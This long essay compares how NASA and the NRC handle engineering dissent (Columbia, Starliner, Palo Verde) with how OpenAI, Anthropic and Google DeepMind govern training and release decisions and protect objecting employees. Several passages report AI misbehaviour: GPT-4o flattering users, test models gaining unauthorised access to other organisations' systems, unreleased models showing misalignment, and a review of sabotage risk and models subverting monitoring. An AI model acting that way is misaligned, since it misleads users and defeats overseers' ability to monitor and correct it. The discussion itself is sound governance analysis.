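### Changed from what?

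All these rules require comparing a system with a description of what somebody reviewed. A reactor's safety report lists the plant's parts, what each must do and which accidents the owner has analysed, so engineers can sensibly ask whether an accident is of a new type. A language model has no equivalent description, because its system card records its results on certain tests, and nobody can list everything it does in millions of conversations.

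The comparison then works poorly. If the description contains only the 2,000 tested conversations, almost everything the agent does is new, and the shop would have to review the agent constantly. If it is only "helps customers with their orders", refunds arguably fall within it. A designer and an overseer could each choose the reading that suits them. Reactor owners and the NRC disagreed about what the rule meant even though they had a detailed report.

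The best reply is that a description should cover what the system is allowed and able to do, not everything it does. The shop's description could state that the agent can read payment records but cannot move money, and the shop could enforce this with a login that lacks permission to issue refunds. Retraining can't alter that login, so the April version would still have had to pass refund requests to staff, however strongly its training rewarded it for settling complaints. Letting the agent issue refunds would require changing the login, and the shop could require a review whenever that happened. NASA's managers relied on similar limits when they let Remote Agent fly.

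This works well for actions such as spending money, sending mail or deleting files, because ordinary software can block them. It is much less effective against harm caused by what a model writes. GPT-4o started flattering people without OpenAI giving it any new permissions, and access controls can't stop an agent from giving a customer bad advice. For such behaviour, the description has to consist of test results and limits on how far they may change, so it will miss anything nobody has thought to measure.

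The description can at least improve with experience. When evaluating a change leads a reactor owner to alter its safety report, the eCFR text requires the owner to judge the next change against the altered report, even before sending the NRC an updated copy. An AI developer could similarly add a test for each surprise and run it on every later version, as OpenAI did for sycophancy after April 2025. The shop could do this for refunds in an afternoon by connecting the agent to a copy of the payment system and adding a few conversations with angry customers demanding refunds to its 2,000 test conversations.

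## How do space and nuclear programmes handle dissent?

Two competent engineers can follow the same review rules and still disagree, and the one who is overruled may believe the decision will kill someone. NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) both have written procedures for such disagreements. NASA introduced its procedures after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

### Three requests for pictures

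About 82 seconds after Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the impact on launch film the next day, but the film didn't show whether there was a hole. NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team to estimate the damage. Engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, found that NASA managers had received three separate requests. The head of the group that studied launch film asked a shuttle manager in person on the second day of the flight. Four days later, a contractor's manager phoned a different NASA manager, and Rodney Rocha, who co-led the Debris Assessment Team, emailed the head of his engineering office. None of the requests went to the Mission Management Team, which made the main decisions during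 the flight.

On 22 January shuttle managers began asking the Defense Department for help getting pictures of the damage. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, tried to find out who had a formal requirement for the pictures. Nobody she asked had one, so she stopped the request without checking with the Debris Assessment Team. The engineers then understood that they had to show a "mandatory" need for pictures. They could hardly do that without knowing how bad the damage was, which was why they wanted the pictures. Rocha wrote an email protesting the refusal but didn't send it because he did not want to bypass his managers.

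On 1 February, hot gas entered Columbia's wing through a hole in its front edge. The shuttle broke apart over Texas, killing all seven people aboard.

Ham had some grounds for her view, since foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights and they had all landed. She also thought the crew could do little about a damaged wing. The board later asked NASA what it could have done if it had found the hole early. NASA judged that it would have been very risky for the crew to attempt a repair, but that it could have launched the shuttle Atlantis to rescue them, with almost no time to spare.

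The board noted that the engineers had been left to prove that the flight was unsafe, as Thiokol's engineers had before Challenger. It recommended an independent technical authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on any exceptions to them. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, the agency created its present system to carry out this recommendation. NASA (2013) also traces its protection of dissenting opinions to the board's report.

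### Dissenting at NASA today

NASA now has three kinds of technical authority, covering engineering, safety and health. Under its governance handbook (NASA 2020, last amended December 2023), they get their authority from the administrator, who heads the agency, through a chain that bypasses the project manager, and their funding doesn't come through the project. A manager who wants an exception to one of their technical requirements has to ask them for it. But the manager remains responsible for the project's safety, so the technical authorities can't run the project.

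Suppose an engineer working on a crewed capsule learns that the project manager intends to fly a new valve after 40 successful tests. All the tests took place above freezing, and she thinks the valve might stick in the cold. Under the handbook, she can agree, disagree but fully support the decision, or raise a Formal Dissent.

NASA needs people to accept most of the decisions they disagree with, because a project that referred every disagreement to headquarters might never launch. An older set of NASA training slides, *Dissenting Opinion Process*, lists remarks that don't amount to a dissent, such as "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it." But if six engineers each have a small doubt about a valve and each decides to live with it, the manager may never learn that all six had doubts.

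If the engineer can't live with the decision, she goes through these steps:

1. She specifically asks for her dissent to be recorded and resolved through the formal process.
2. She and the manager jointly write down the facts they agree on, then their positions, reasons and recommendations.
3. They present this together to the next level of management.
4. If she is dissatisfied with the outcome, or with how the managers reached it, she can appeal to the level above, and so on up to the administrator.

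NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023), a training presentation, makes the technical authorities responsible for guiding a dissent through the process. The director of the dissenter's NASA centre can also ask for a quick hearing at any level. Anyone who rejects the dissent while the dissenter can still appeal must explain why to the dissenter and to their own superiors.

The joint statement of facts would probably have helped most in January 2003. Ham would have learned who wanted the pictures, and Rocha's team would have learned that she hadn't found the formal requirement she was looking for. In the valve dispute, the engineer and the manager would quickly agree on the 40 tests. They might then find that they disagree only about whether the results of warm tests hold in the cold, which they can settle by testing the valve in a freezer.

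A dissent must have "a clear and sound rationale", and NASA excludes "vague or unyielding opposition". This protects managers from people who won't accept losing, but it could exclude an expert's justified unease. Boisjoly couldn't quantify his worry about cold O-rings, and OpenAI's testers could say only that GPT-4o felt slightly off. The engineer can partly get around this by asking for information. Although she can't show that the valve will stick, she can point out that nobody has tested it below freezing.

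A Formal Dissent doesn't automatically stop work. Under NPR 7120.5, NASA's requirements for managing space-flight projects, a manager may go ahead at risk during the appeal if the next level of management knows. This is sensible when the work is easy to undo, but a slow appeal about a valve is of little use if the valve is about to fly.

NPR 7120.5 also requires the manager to formally accept any remaining risk, and the relevant technical authorities to agree that it is acceptable. If people could be hurt, they or their representatives must consent to the risk. In the valve example, that includes the astronauts. The Challenger crew, by contrast, never heard about the argument over the O-rings.

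### Disagreeing inside a nuclear regulator

At the NRC, the dissenters are overseers who object to other overseers' judgement. Suppose a reviewer thinks the agency is about to approve a reactor pump based on a faulty calculation. Under NRC policy, he is expected to raise this with his supervisor first, which should settle most disagreements. He can also take it to a more senior manager under the agency's Open Door Policy. If talking doesn't work, his next step depends on whether the approval is still a draft.

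| | NRC non-concurrence | NRC Differing Professional Opinion | NASA Formal Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it challenges | A draft document | An established position | A decision or action |
| Who can use it | Employees involved in the document | Employees and contractors | Members of the team |
| Who examines it | The managers responsible for the document | A panel, usually of three | The next level of management |
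| Who decides | The manager who signs the document | Usually the director of the office concerned | The next level of management |
| What the dissenter can do next | File a Differing Professional Opinion once the position is final | Appeal, usually to the agency's top staff official | Appeal, as far as the administrator |

In a non-concurrence, the reviewer writes down why he won't agree to the draft. His supervisor comments, and the managers responsible for the document must answer him in writing. They may correct the calculation or explain why they think it is right. They can still issue the approval over his objection, but the objection and the answer go into the official record, and he can ask for both to be made public with the document.

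A Differing Professional Opinion takes more work. In October 2008 an NRC employee filed one objecting to how the agency's staff were closing Generic Safety Issue 191, the risk that debris from a broken pipe could clog the strainers that protect a reactor's emergency cooling pumps. The NRC accepted the filing the same day.

*Ad Hoc Review Panel* (Leeds, 2008) records that, 29 days later, the director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation appointed three people to review the case. The director was Eric Leeds himself, and the employee was criticising the work of Leeds's own office. Under the programme's rules, a director in this position also makes the decision after the panel reports. To compensate, the rules let the dissenter suggest people for one of the places on the panel.

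The dissenter can also appeal to someone above the director. According to case documents from the NRC (2010), the dispute had reached Bill Borchardt, the agency's top staff official, by July 2009, and Leeds had sent him a statement of his views on the appeal. Reaching that stage had taken more than nine months. The NRC can publish the file of a closed case if the dissenter wants it to. Here, it released the documents after a Freedom of Information Act request.

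Delay matters more when the disputed permission is short. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a case at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, where one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test run. The licence allowed the reactor to run for ten days with only one working generator. The owner asked for 21 days, then 62, and the NRC agreed. NRC staff filed Differing Professional Opinions against the approvals. Lochbaum worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the NRC, but his account of the timetable doesn't depend on his opinions.

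A 2002 review panel used a maximum of 120 days for handling a case. At that pace, the 62 days at Palo Verde could have ended before the dissenters got an answer. A late answer might still have improved the next decision, but it couldn't have changed how the reactor ran in the meantime. The NRC (2023) has since added a rapid resolution process to the programme.

### Who uses the NRC's procedures?

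Few people use the formal dissent channels. The NRC has roughly 3,000 to 4,000 employees, but its charts for 2007 to 2019 show no year with more than 25 non-concurrences. Differing Professional Opinions were even rarer.

A low number could mean that informal discussions resolve most disagreements, or that employees are afraid to file. To tell which, one would need to know how many employees kept quiet about a serious objection, and why.

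There is evidence that fear has been part of the explanation. The 2002 panel that examined the programme was made up of senior managers and a representative of the employees' union. According to its slides, the agency needed to "minimize fear of retaliation" and should recognise employees for filing (NRC, 2002). The panel also recommended an appeal stage, which the programme now has. It would have had little reason to mention retaliation if employees had felt safe. But this evidence is more than twenty years old, and it doesn't establish how many people were afraid then or are afraid now.

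The NRC later collected employees' concerns again in a wider review of its dissent procedures. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) describes a June 2025 workshop where former commissioners, senior leaders and staff discussed how to improve both procedures. A month earlier, President Trump had ordered the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. Such a deadline can stop a review from dragging on, but it also makes a late objection more disruptive for everyone else working on the application, and so harder to raise.

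### Bringing Starliner home

Boeing's Starliner capsule severely tested NASA's procedures in 2024. Starliner was built to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, and its first crewed flight took off on 5 June with Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams aboard. The Space Review's *We failed them* describes how five thrusters failed near the station, leaving Starliner unable to move forward. The crew and controllers got four working again, and Starliner docked.

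Wilmore and Williams had expected to stay for about eight days, but NASA and Boeing spent most of the summer arguing about whether Starliner could bring them back. In early August Boeing said publicly that it was still confident the spacecraft could. It had evidence for this, since most of the failed thrusters had recovered and worked when engineers fired them at the station. But ground tests that July suggested heat could make a seal inside a thruster swell and restrict the flow of propellant. NASA's engineers couldn't predict with enough confidence how the thrusters would perform on the way down.

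On 24 August NASA announced that Starliner would return empty. It landed safely two weeks later. The astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

An independent team interviewed 66 people about the Starliner mission, from senior managers to engineers, and NASA published the team's report in February 2026. Roberto (2026), in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, quotes a passage on the dispute. The leaders of Boeing's team and of NASA's Commercial Crew Program, which was responsible for Starliner, kept indicating that they were ready to undock. Many people thought this was premature. NASA's technical authorities and others outside the programme felt that the programme undervalued or ignored their views. Getting more data analysed before the final decision required what the investigators call "governance intervention".

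Some people stopped objecting. One interviewee recalled colleagues asking why they should bother, since a leader was "driving in one direction". Others said there was yelling in the meetings. According to The Space Review, the mission managers published no agendas, so people attended every meeting in case it was the one that decided how the crew would return. Some also felt that NASA had to show the spacecraft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. NASA had created its technical authorities after Columbia partly to prevent that reversal.

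The investigators gathered these memories of a bitter argument after everyone knew how it had ended. People who felt ignored may remember it as worse than it was. But several interviewees brought up the unprofessional behaviour without being asked, and NASA's leaders accepted the findings even though they embarrassed the agency.

The managers who wanted to use Starliner also had a case. The investigators found that discussions focused mainly on crew safety throughout. Some interviewees suggested that experience with the shuttle had influenced several leaders, since a shuttle crew in trouble usually had nowhere to wait and no other way home. Discussions improved later in the mission, after Boeing changed some key staff. The Spokesman-Review reports that the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA and Congress, commended the agency for putting the astronauts' safety first.

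Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on that panel, thinks NASA made the argument harder by not declaring a mishap or a "high-visibility close call" soon after Starliner docked. He said a declaration would have clarified who had the authority to decide and how they would do so. NASA had detailed rules for individual dissents, but people were still unsure which meeting would produce the decision.

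### An answer, but not always the right one

Starliner's safe landing doesn't prove that Boeing was right, any more than Columbia's earlier landings proved that foam was harmless. On the way down, a thruster failed in the crew module, a different part from the one NASA and Boeing had argued about. According to the investigators, anyone aboard would have died if the one remaining thruster for that axis had also failed. The failure doesn't settle the original argument, but it shows that the spacecraft had more wrong with it than either side knew in August.

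NASA's decision to return Starliner empty looks sound, but its earlier decision to launch it with a crew looks much worse, even though NASA had the same technical authorities and dissent process for both. Thrusters had failed on both earlier uncrewed flights, in 2019 and 2022, and tests before the first flight had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their qualified limits. NASA accepted the risk without resolving it. Isaacman (2026), who became NASA's administrator after the mission, told staff in *Message from Jared Isaacman* that Boeing had built the spacecraft, but that NASA had approved variances and agreed to fly it.

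NASA also wanted Boeing to succeed. It had hired both Boeing and SpaceX so that it could still reach the station if one of them had to stop flying. The investigators named this desire for two providers as a root cause, because it led the programme to accept more risk. They also blamed Boeing's inadequate engineering of the thruster system and NASA's early hands-off approach, which left the agency without enough information about the spacecraft. An appeal doesn't help much when the people hearing it share the desire that distorted the original decision, or when nobody has collected the data to support a dissent.

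NASA's and the NRC's procedures can secure an answer from a named person and, if people use the procedures, a record. Even if the answer is wrong, an investigator can use the record to find out what managers knew, and the next engineer with the same worry can learn that someone raised it before. In the valve case, a manager who writes "I accept this risk although nobody has tested the valve below freezing" must at least face the lack of testing, and will find it harder to forget afterwards.

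NASA eventually held its leaders accountable for Starliner too. A week after the investigators' report came out, it replaced Steve Stich, who ran the Commercial Crew Program, and Ken Bowersox, the head of space operations, who was retiring. SpacePolicyOnline's *Two Top NASA Spaceflight Leaders Replaced* notes that Isaacman had promised leadership changes over Starliner, although he didn't mention the spacecraft when he announced the replacements. Boeing said it had made substantial progress on the technical faults and changed its culture. On 28 September NASA (2026) said it and Boeing planned more crewed missions and would certify a new rocket for Starliner.

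### What a separate budget is for

Any organisation could adopt much of NASA's dissent process in a week at little expense. It could have the two sides write down the facts they agree on, and require a manager to explain why an objection failed, without creating a new department. A right of appeal would also add little expense, as long as someone senior has time to hear appeals.

A separate budget and career line matter when an objector must keep objecting. If the engineer with the valve works directly for the project, the manager she opposes might decide her next assignment, write her appraisal and control the money for cold tests. If she works for a technical authority, other people make those decisions, and her own organisation may be able to pay for the tests. She can also refuse to agree that the remaining risk is acceptable without voting to stop funding for the project that employs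 her.

The NRC has no equivalent separation for a reviewer who files a Differing Professional Opinion. The reviewer usually still works in the office whose position he challenged, so he depends more on rules against retaliation and on his managers' fairness. This may be one reason the 2002 panel paid so much attention to fear.

On Starliner, the Commercial Crew Program couldn't cut off the technical authorities' funding, and they were still pressing their doubts when more senior managers stepped in. Their independence didn't make people listen to them or treat them politely, though. Nobody can know whether the crew would have come home on Starliner without the technical authorities, but it is at least plausible, because the programme's leaders were ready to undock before NASA had finished its analysis.

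Independence also has drawbacks, since specialists outside a project usually know it less well and lose less from a delay. When NASA reconsidered the arrangement in 2018, it dropped a proposal to narrow the technical authorities' formal role after receiving comments, and kept their independent funding (*BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive*, 2018).

Independent funding also has to pay for enough people. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's report for 2025 listed technical authority and the workforce among the sources of NASA's biggest challenges. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit safety panel* reports that budget cuts were shrinking the agency's staff to its smallest size since 1960, while it bought more of its spaceflight as a service from companies. If a technical authority has too few engineers to do its own analysis, it has to judge a spacecraft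 mainly from the calculations of the company that built it.

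## Who has the last word inside AI companies?

NASA's technical authorities can refuse to agree that a risk is acceptable, and the project manager has to deal with the refusal. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the group reads two reports on a new model, one about its dangerous capabilities and one about its safeguards. The group can recommend releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening its safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

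The framework's governance appendix defines "leadership" as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. These leaders also appoint the group's members. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. The committee gained firmer powers in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business after negotiating with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. It can now halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair can't also sit on the board of the business that sells the models.

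On paper, the board and its committee can overrule the chief executive on a release, but they have to know about the release first. OpenAI's directors learned of the GPT-4 test in India only by accident.

The rules also apply mostly to releases. A model with what OpenAI calls "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, but only a model at the more dangerous "Critical" level also needs them during development. The tests that led to the Hugging Face attack were internal, so OpenAI could probably have run them without asking the group and still followed the rules as written.

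### Where OpenAI's wording leaves room

OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels, and to write down why it considers a risk acceptable. It decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and "may" ask outside experts for their opinions. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved" for further development, internal use or release, but OpenAI doesn't specify there who approves it.

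Some of this discretion allows OpenAI to be more careful. The company treats the results of a single round of capability tests as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, since users may later get more out of it. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. A fixed cutoff score would be easier for outsiders to check, but it would give OpenAI less reason to hold back a model that scored just below it on a poor test.

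Competition can change the requirements too. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust them if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective. One argument for this is that holding back a model prevents less harm if a rival already sells the same capability with no protection. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met every condition except the announcement.

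The company's post of 18 November 2026 is harder to interpret. OpenAI says that it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before it reaches customers. It adds that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. If "may" means that the group sees only some of these decisions, its role is weaker than in April 2025, when OpenAI said that the group reviews both reports. OpenAI could also be loosely summarising a broader process, since the new reviews cover research work that the older rules mostly left out. An employee who thought the group should have seen a particular decision couldn't prove it from that sentence.

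### Vetoes over training runs

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 cover training, where the older rules are weakest. OpenAI writes in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a full safety case, though OpenAI doubts it can yet make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

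卜淑情, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how a run would get approval:

1. The training team prepares the safety case, which covers how it trains the model, how it contains it and how it monitors it.
2. A colleague writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of research or a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
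4. If anyone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI immediately starts a plan to pause every affected run.

OpenAI's guidelines require somebody to write a dissent for every run, so criticism is part of the job, whereas an engineer at NASA has to decide to dissent and may annoy a manager by doing so. A tester who thinks a model feels slightly off could tell whoever is writing the dissent. But a colleague who has to object may write a routine objection, particularly for the tenth run in a row, and the training team could answer it just as routinely.

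The guidelines also make the leaders of a run answerable, including in their performance reviews, for its safety case and for the response to any incident. This gives them a personal reason to care about safety, which they may otherwise leave to another department. The effect depends largely on how OpenAI scores the reviews, because if leaders lose marks for every reported incident, the easiest way to improve their scores is to report fewer incidents.

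Under another rule, described in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a run should pause automatically if staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert within a set time. Acknowledging an alert is much easier than showing that it is false, as OpenAI's August rule expects teams to do if they want to keep going. IT之家 adds that OpenAI wants to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models. It could then remove the effects, which might have helped when the goblin habit spread from one model to the next.

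In September OpenAI presented all this as recommendations it was still putting into effect. By 18 November it said it had introduced safety cases, and it described the safety review between stages as a requirement. These statements are good evidence that the company now writes safety cases, but weaker evidence that a dissent accompanies each one or that a chief scientist could stop an expensive run against the chief executive's wishes.

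### Three vetoes at one level

thezvi has long wanted many people to be able to veto training and releases, and objects that OpenAI's three named reviewers all sit at one level of management. He would add the board and members of the technical staff.

The objection is stronger than it may seem, because several vetoes help most when the people holding them make different mistakes. Suppose each of three reviewers would block 40% of unsafe runs. If their judgements are independent, at least one of them will block an unsafe run about 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). But if all three rely on the same briefing and worry about the same release date, they will tend to miss the same problems, and the figure could be little better than 40%. Adding another vice-president would then help much less than adding an engineer who had worked on the run.

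Extra vetoes also block safe runs. If each reviewer wrongly stops 5% of safe runs, three independent reviewers together stop about 14%, and twenty stop about 64%. OpenAI could hardly give a veto to everyone who works on a model. It could give one to a few engineers chosen for each run, or let any engineer force the board committee to look at a run before it continues.

OpenAI's recent reorganisation makes the three vetoes look less independent. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that the company merged safety back into research in July, and that its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left at the same time. Safety staff who work inside research may notice problems earlier and get changes made more easily. But if the head of safety answers to the head of research, they would have to oppose their own boss to veto a run.

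The list of reviewers may also leave out influential people. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, are not among the three reviewers, although employees told Frenkel and colleagues that both made many security decisions. Weak security was a large part of what went wrong in July.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that reviewers could judge a safety case well. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. He expects reviewers to fall back on unprincipled judgement and thinks that, under heavy pressure to continue, they will probably approve dangerous models. In the plan he criticises, outside auditors judge the cases. Executives who want the model finished would feel more of that pressure than auditors do. But a reviewer doesn't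 need a theory of safe AI to notice that a team has no evidence for one of its claims. The guidelines put the burden of proof on the training team, so an unconvinced reviewer who is willing to use the veto can reject a run without proving that it is dangerous.

### Anthropic's responsible officer

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its rulebook for catastrophic risks, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards and whether the company may deploy it. In 2025 the officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, so one of the two people applying the policy also helped to lead the research it was meant to restrain.

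Before going ahead, the two had to share their decision and the reports behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) describes this as escalation for high-risk cases. The directors had to approve changes to the policy itself but not a release, though they would hear about a release in advance, unlike OpenAI's directors in 2022.

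The 2025 policy also let employees who thought the company was breaking its own rules report this anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation. A complaint about the officer could go to a member of the board, which also received regular updates on serious cases. But the procedure covered only breaches of the policy, and Apollo Research's warning about Claude Opus 4 would not obviously have counted as one.

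In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy around regular Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. Semafor reported that the company also dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A reviewer can therefore show that the safeguards are too weak and still fail to get a pause, because the company's leaders also have to consider how far ahead they are.

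METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that the first three companies to publish frontier AI safety policies all set conditions for halting development and deployment. They were much vaguer about oversight by boards or outsiders, which they only intended to explore. Since then, Anthropic has weakened its condition for halting, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed more outside oversight.

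### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind runs tests meant to give early warning that a model is approaching a dangerous level of capability. If a model reaches an alert threshold in these tests, staff draw up a response plan. According to the company's framework, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" then review and approve the plan.

Its three examples are Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. These councils have more formal power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group because they approve the plan rather than advise on it. But the list uses "such as" and "and/or", so the company can choose which council to ask and could ask only one. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, led the AGI Safety Council in 2025. He understands the technology well, but he is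 not an outsider to the people building it.

Outsiders see little of these decisions while a company is making them. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company as saying that the assessors' work will complement its safety cases. He also quotes Apollo Research, one of the four, as saying that OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply for being unfavourable.

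| | OpenAI, releases | OpenAI, training guidelines | Anthropic, May 2025 policy | Google DeepMind, 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Safety Advisory Group | A colleague who writes a dissent, then senior leaders | One team measures, another criticises its report | One or more councils |
| Who decides | Leadership | The senior leaders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The councils, for response plans |
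| Who can veto | The board and its safety committee | Research head or vice-president, head of safety and chief scientist, each alone | Nobody else; the board and the Trust are told first | Any council asked to approve the plan |
| Is dissent recorded? | Not required by the *Frontier Governance Framework* | Yes, and the training team must answer | Only reports that the company broke the policy | No set procedure |
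| Does anyone outside see it? | System cards; four embedded assessors | Auditors; public findings after serious incidents | Published reports; METR staff since October 2026 | Model cards |

### A pause at one company and not the other

OpenAI and Anthropic announced different decisions about pausing AI work within a few days of each other in August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Anthropic published a 186-page report on Friday 14 August and said it wouldn't have to pause work on its most capable models if people followed the report's safeguards. The next Tuesday, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its work.

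The two companies could both have been right, because they had different models. OpenAI had just found that it couldn't rule out a critical level of hacking ability in Astra, and Sam Altman also said that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might make a pause necessary.

Anthropic's position depended on people following its safeguard. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, because someone had accidentally given them internet access. A safeguard that works when everyone follows it doesn't protect against such mistakes, so an overseer would also want to know how often people make them. Anthropic later delayed a model's training, which suggests that its confidence in August was limited.

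OpenAI's pause could reflect weaker safeguards as easily as higher standards, so it was not obviously the more cautious choice either. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, called it a positive sign and argued that a delay should last long enough to meet reasonable safety standards rather than for a fixed period. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that the length of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company. Executives at each company decided for themselves whether they had done enough. OpenAI said at the time that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dated from 2023.

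### What protects an employee who objects

An employee who thinks that leaders have broken these rules may be afraid to report it. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has protected some employees who do, but only those whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who measures a model's hacking ability for OpenAI would qualify. An engineer on the payments team who overhears that a test has no monitoring probably wouldn't, and neither would a contractor.

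The employee must have reasonable cause to believe, but need not prove, either that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of harm, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a model that evades its developer's control.

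The second ground also covers broken safety commitments, because the Act requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If OpenAI broke a promise in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a covered employee could report it even if it put nobody in danger. A vague framework gives employees less to report under this ground, since a company that says only that it "may" hold a review breaks no promise by skipping it.

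The Act protects reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's managers and colleagues with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or outside researchers, so it would probably have done little to protect the kind of contact OpenAI investigated before the October dismissals. If their jobs qualified, the two employees who emailed executives about monitoring used a protected route. The law would then have stopped OpenAI from punishing them for it, but the executives could still turn them down.

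Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass the reports to officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. OpenAI lists escalation by employees among the ways it learns of safety incidents, but its framework contains no terms to protect them, so they have to look for protection in the law and the company's other policies.

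An older California law protects some of the people whom SB 53 leaves out. It covers any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the government or a superior. The payments engineer could rely on it if the missing monitoring broke a law, but not if it was merely unwise.

European protection is wider in some ways. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. It extends to contractors, former employees and job applicants, who can go straight to a public authority. They can also go to the press in some circumstances, such as when the authority fails to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. But the report must concern a breach of the law, and the directive works through the national laws of member states, so an engineer in San Francisco might struggle to use it. The directive doesn't cover Google DeepMind's staff in London,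 but a British law protects workers who report dangers to health and safety.

No US federal law written specifically for AI workers seems to have been in force by December 2026. Existing federal law protects people who report securities violations, which would help an employee if a company misled its investors about safety. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would also protect people, including contractors, who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even when nobody has broken a law.

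Most objections that AI companies have received from their reviewers would fall outside all these laws. A tester who thought that GPT-4o felt slightly off in April 2025 had no catastrophe or broken rule to report, so whether the objection counted depended entirely on OpenAI's own procedures.

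## Can outsiders settle the dispute?

The testers who felt uneasy about GPT-4o worked under OpenAI's rules and had to accept its decision. An outsider doesn't answer to the people who want to release a model, but still has to get enough information to judge it. Even then, the company may be free to ignore the outsider's findings.

### METR reviews Anthropic's argument

In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on whether its models might sabotage people's work, for example by secretly weakening safety research. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of such actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published two reviews with the report, one by its own staff and one by METR.

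METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR read drafts with and without the passages Anthropic meant to keep secret, so it could judge whether the secrecy was reasonable. Anthropic relied partly on its new models being similar to older ones, and it told METR how much more computing power it had used to train the new ones, which was information the public could not check.

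METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk. It also questioned employees in writing and in interviews. In one case, its questions helped Anthropic notice, without a test, that employees who assumed they agreed had miscommunicated about whether some training methods might make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor.

But METR was criticising Anthropic's case, not building its own. Anthropic chose most of the evidence, so the review could easily have missed a danger that nobody at the company had considered. METR also warned that this kind of evidence may stop being reliable once models can subvert tests and monitoring.

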